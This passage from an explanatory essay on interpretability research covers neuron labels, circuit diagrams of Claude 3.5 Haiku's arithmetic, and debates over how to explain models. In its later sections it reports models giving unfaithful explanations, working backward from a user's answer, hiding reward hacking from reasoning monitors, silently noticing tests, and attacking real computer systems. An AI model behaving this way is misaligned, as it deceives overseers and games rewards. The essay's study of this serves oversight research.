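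Researchers have since made the method cheaper and its tests harder. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, estimated that it could label 1.5 million features of GPT-2 with an open model for $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests a neuron's description in four ways. A reader of the description has to pick out the passages that activate the neuron, identify which of its roles a passage involves, predict its activations, and write new text that will activate it. The last test is demanding because the reader has to come up with an example instead of judging one that somebody else chose.

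Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the full list of activations at one point in a run, rather than one neuron at a time. They train one copy of the model to turn the list into a paragraph and a second copy to turn the paragraph back into the list. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt list is close to the original. It does not directly reward the paragraph for being true or readable, and the two copies could in principle end up using a code that only they can decode. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nevertheless found that the paragraphs became more informative as training went on. A person can learn from such a paragraph what information the model has at that moment, but not which weights put it there.

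### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

To explain an answer, researchers also have to connect the labeled parts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic. They trained a substitute for the model's hidden layers that has many more units but activates only a few at a time. These units are usually easier to label than the originals. For a given prompt, the researchers could then diagram which units were active and how strongly each one promoted the others and the answer.

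The diagram for 36 + 59 has two main parallel paths. In the size path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums of about 92. In the last-digit path, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" lead to a feature that works like an entry in a memorized addition table and promotes answers ending in 5. The size path is too imprecise to separate 94 from 95, and the last-digit path alone would also allow 85. Together they leave 95 as the one good candidate, because it ends in 5 and is only 3 away from 92, while 85 is 7 away.

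Nothing in the diagram corresponds to carrying a 1. The procedure is more like the one in the modular-addition networks, where each circle rules out answers that the others leave open.

A diagram of the substitute could show something that Haiku itself doesn't do. To check, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed groups of features in the real model and looked at whether later features and the answer changed as the diagram predicted. If the two paths are real, suppressing the last-digit path should produce answers of roughly the right size with the wrong last digit, and suppressing the size path should produce answers that end in 5 but may be far too large or too small. The effects broadly matched their diagrams.

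Another experiment in the same study examined how Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in several languages. When the researchers swapped in features for "synonym", "hot" or another language, the answer changed to match. However, switching from opposites to synonyms took about four times the usual activation, which is more than the model would normally produce. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about an ordinary run than about what the features can do.

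A person who knows about the two paths can predict what kinds of mistakes Haiku will make. If the size estimate for 36 + 59 were 88 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, and the answer would be wrong by ten. Lindsey and colleagues also found the addition-table features active in text with no visible sum, such as citations in which the model was apparently working out a journal's year from its volume number. Damaging those features should therefore cause wrong dates in references as well as wrong sums. An operator who had only done the multiplications for 36 + 59 by hand would have no reason to expect the wrong dates.

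When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, its reply described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and separately learned to do addition. Haiku's reply resembles that of an operator who reads Chinese and says that the customer didn't eat because the hamburger was burned. Both replies give a sensible reason for the answer, but neither describes how the calculation produced it.

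Lindsey and colleagues judged that the technique gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's plain-language account of the research, the diagrams capture only a fraction of the computation even for short, simple prompts. A person needed a few hours to read the diagram for a prompt of only tens of words.

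### Rival accounts of arithmetic

Other groups have described addition in language models differently. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues studied several open models, including Llama 3, and found a fairly small set of neurons that matter for arithmetic. Each neuron follows a simple rule, such as activating when one of the numbers falls within a certain range, and raises the scores of answers that fit the rule. No single rule is reliable, but the right answer tends to fit more of them than any wrong answer does. Nikankin and colleagues called this set of rules a "bag of heuristics" and found that it accounted for most of the models' accuracy on arithmetic.

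In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three open models represent numbers on a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. Position along the spring gives a number's size, and position around it gives the remainder when the number is divided by a period. The helix has several periods, including 10 and 100. With a period of 10, each step of 1 turns through 36°, so 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, a full turn plus 180°, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 95. On this account, a language model adds by a method much like the clock formula.

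These accounts overlap, despite their different names. A neuron that activates for sums ending in 5 could be described as a rule of thumb, as part of an addition table or as a reading of an angle on the helix. The groups also studied different models, so all three could be right about the models they studied.

The two explanations predict different effects from damage. If the model uses a table with a separate entry for "6 and 9", it could lose that entry and still get 7 + 8 right, although that sum also ends in 5. If it finds last digits by turning a circle, damage to the circle should cause errors in both sums. The dispute matters to anyone who plans to shrink or edit the model, but not to someone who only wants to know whether it will get 36 + 59 right.

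### Whether single neurons carry meaning

Anthropic's researchers used a substitute for Haiku's neurons because they thought the neurons themselves were unreadable. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) had written in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding", since many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more features to represent than neurons packs unrelated features into the same neurons. This fits well with Smolensky's hypothesis that concepts are patterns over many units.

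The best-known example was a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata, who helped make the case for superposition with examples like this, now thinks he misread them. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he argues that most neurons can be understood directly. He thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape shared by both, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of a report in MIT Technology Review.

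Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with newer design elements meant to help deep layers learn. In the retrained network, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. When he made the network smaller, its neurons covered broader categories, such as all cars, and did not combine unrelated things. This is good evidence against superposition in this network, because a lack of room should have forced unrelated features together.

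For language models, he relies on preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open model. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Many apparent oddities turn out to be offshoots of a main job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

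Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations the researcher includes and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, and a strict judge might call those separate things. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found similar results by a different method. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they compared neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders, which many researchers train to use in place of neurons. They found that explaining a model's behavior took no more neurons than features, and that small groups of neurons could steer what the model wrote.

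In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 responds to a question about a password-cracking tool and to a question about the author of a Gospel. The questions have almost nothing in common, but in both cases the neuron promotes the word "John", as in John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. An automatic description of when the neuron activates did not mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

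They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent something related to that fact. So Smolensky may have been right that knowledge is distributed, but too pessimistic about whether the units that share it can have roles that people can understand.

Critics doubt that this changes much. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford, who also worked on the stricter tests of GPT-4's descriptions, considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. *Media Monitor* also quotes Jacob Hilton of ARC, who estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. A researcher could have an accurate label for most neurons and still know very little about how they work together, and ARC got stuck on that second problem with its 432-weight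 network.

Size is another difficulty. When Tigges and colleagues kept only the most active 8% or so of the relevant neurons for each token in one model, its error rose by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with the same limit on error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many per token.

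### What labeled neurons would give an operator

Suppose each of the roughly 1.6 million neurons in Qwen3-32B had an accurate label. A person running the model by hand at one multiply-and-add a second would need about a thousand years per token. If a computer supplied the trace, a person reading one label a second could read them all in 19 days. If only a fifth of the neurons mattered for a given token, as in the largest Gemma 3 model, the reading would take about four days.

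Someone who wanted to know why the model wrote "John" could go straight to the neurons that promoted that word most strongly and check what had activated them. They could then switch those neurons off and see whether the word disappeared. Labels help most with this kind of question because they help the reader choose which of millions of possible changes to try.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried such uses in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They picked neurons by what activates them and what they add, then used those neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples. Using neurons to steer a model's behavior worked about as well as trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find behaviors that somebody had deliberately trained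 into a model and hidden. Shone and Dunlap also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, which someone who read only the model's answers could easily miss.

Even accurate labels would leave out a lot. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that nearly always relates to Colorado but occasionally to tornadoes, and someone who had read only the label "Colorado" would mispredict it in the tornado cases. If 2% to 4% of Qwen3-32B's poles have no known function, then between 65,000 and 130,000 poles are unexplained, and some of them may be important.

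The connections between labeled parts can mislead too. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) examined the strength of the links between features in a one-layer language model. Two features that are never active together can have a strong link because all the features pass through the same limited set of numbers. If a feature for knitting had a large weight to one for tax law, an operator might conclude that the model connects the two subjects, even though the weight serves no function. A person has to check which links matter on real text before treating them as part of an explanation.

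Even with accurate labels and reliable links, a large model's trace would be about as hard to use as a trace of the restaurant program with ten million accurate rules.

### Written reasoning as a second record

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is also a step-by-step record of a run, but it is readable by anyone, unlike a trace. A model asked for the price of 12 tickets at $35 with a 10% discount may write that 12 × 35 is 420, that 10% of 420 is 42, and that the total is $378.

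Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 came after its answer, so the explanation can't have caused the answer. Reasoning written before the answer can affect it, because the model takes each token it has written as input for the next. If somebody changes 420 to 520 in the written reasoning and the final answer changes from $378 to $468, the model was using that step. If the answer stays at $378, the model produced it some other way.

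Lindsey and colleagues found a case in which Haiku's written steps reversed the order of its computation. They asked it to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5 and round down, and mentioned that the user had got 4. Haiku can't compute such a cosine on its own. It wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, but the diagram showed that it had worked backward from the user's 4 to a number that gives 4 when multiplied by 5. A reader would have thought that the 0.8 led to the 4.

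Training can also make a model's written reasoning a less accurate account of what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task, accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, signs of hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26%, while words about hacking in its reasoning became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

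If those signs are a fair measure of how often the model hacked, there were about 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11 to about 46, while those it mentioned fell from 89 to about 80. Someone who relied on the reasoning to track hacking would have seen a decrease, although the total increased.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the penalized run. That was one small run and not part of a released model, but Dragan and Popa (2026) cite it in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

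Written reasoning may also become less complete without any such penalty. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Researchers can partly make up for this by looking at activations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their paragraphs to check Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the activations indicated that the model was being tested, though it had written nothing about a test. They confirmed these findings with other methods.

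A model's written reasoning is still far easier to read than a trace of its computation, and it often gives a person a good idea of what the model will do next. A person who wants to rely on the reasoning has to test whether the answer depends on it, as with any other explanation.

### Whether full explanation is a sensible goal

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should stop trying to explain models from the bottom up. They doubted that anyone could reduce a model that takes up terabytes to an explanation people can grasp without losing what matters. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking single molecules, and psychologists don't explain behavior neuron by neuron. They also pointed out that years of work on one promising technique after another had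 produced few practical results. They preferred to start from large patterns of activation associated with traits like honesty, and to work downward only where that helps.

Their point about size is much the same as Lillicrap and Kording's argument from compressibility. Both allow that particular questions can be answered, such as why a model wrote "John". The neuron findings of 2026 don't really counter the point about size, because 1.6 million accurate labels are not a compact explanation.

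Repeated failures have persuaded some of the field's leaders to move away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Neel Nanda, who led the first detailed account of how a neural network does modular addition, now runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which he wrote with his colleagues, announced that the team had made this change. It would work directly on problems that matter for AI safety and judge its progress by measurable results on test tasks. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gave the example of Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model often remarked that it was being tested, so its good behavior might not have carried over to real use. Anthropic's researchers didn't need to know how the model recognized a test to investigate this; they turned down the activations that went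 with such remarks and looked at whether its behavior got worse.

OpenAI has tried to make full explanation easier by changing the network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues trained small language models on computer code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero (about 999 out of 1,000 in the sparsest models). Each neuron then has only a few connections for a person to follow.

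One task was to close quoted text in Python code with the correct quotation mark, single or double. The part of the model that does this is small enough to describe in full. One neuron detects a quotation mark of either kind, and another tells the two kinds apart. Attention then finds the opening mark and copies its kind to the end of the text, where the model writes the matching mark. This part still did the task after the researchers removed everything else, and the model failed when they removed the part's few connections.

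This is about as good as explanations of language models get, but Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. They also had not managed to keep large sparse models readable. Moreover, sparse models explain ordinary ones only if the two work in similar ways. Cammarata's results with InceptionV1 are encouraging because changes that engineers made for other reasons made that network easier to read without making it larger.

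Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for ambitious interpretability research in a 2025 essay. He wrote that because people don't understand how models work inside, they can't meaningfully predict harmful behavior and so struggle to rule it out. His company's interpretability team has since changed course as well. For years it mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into readable parts. Lindsey writes that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehavior that a model doesn't put into words and tracing unwanted behavior to its causes. His reasons include that written reasoning may become less informative, and that Claude models had recently attacked real computer systems and investigators needed to know what had driven the models' decisions.

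The narrower aims are easier to test. Researchers can plant a hidden behavior in a model and count how often an auditor finds it, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a model is fully understood. The change of direction therefore seems reasonable, especially while models are causing real incidents.

The pragmatic approach gives up something the field's founders wanted. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that they hoped to find problems before anyone ran into them, including problems in models not yet built. Researchers can show that a detector catches the kinds of misbehavior they thought to test, but they can't infer from those results what it will do with other kinds. To rule out missed misbehavior, they would need to know something about how the model behaves on inputs nobody has tried. Gross and colleagues could prove such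 things about a network that picks the largest of four numbers, but so far neither the ambitious nor the pragmatic researchers can do so for a large language model.
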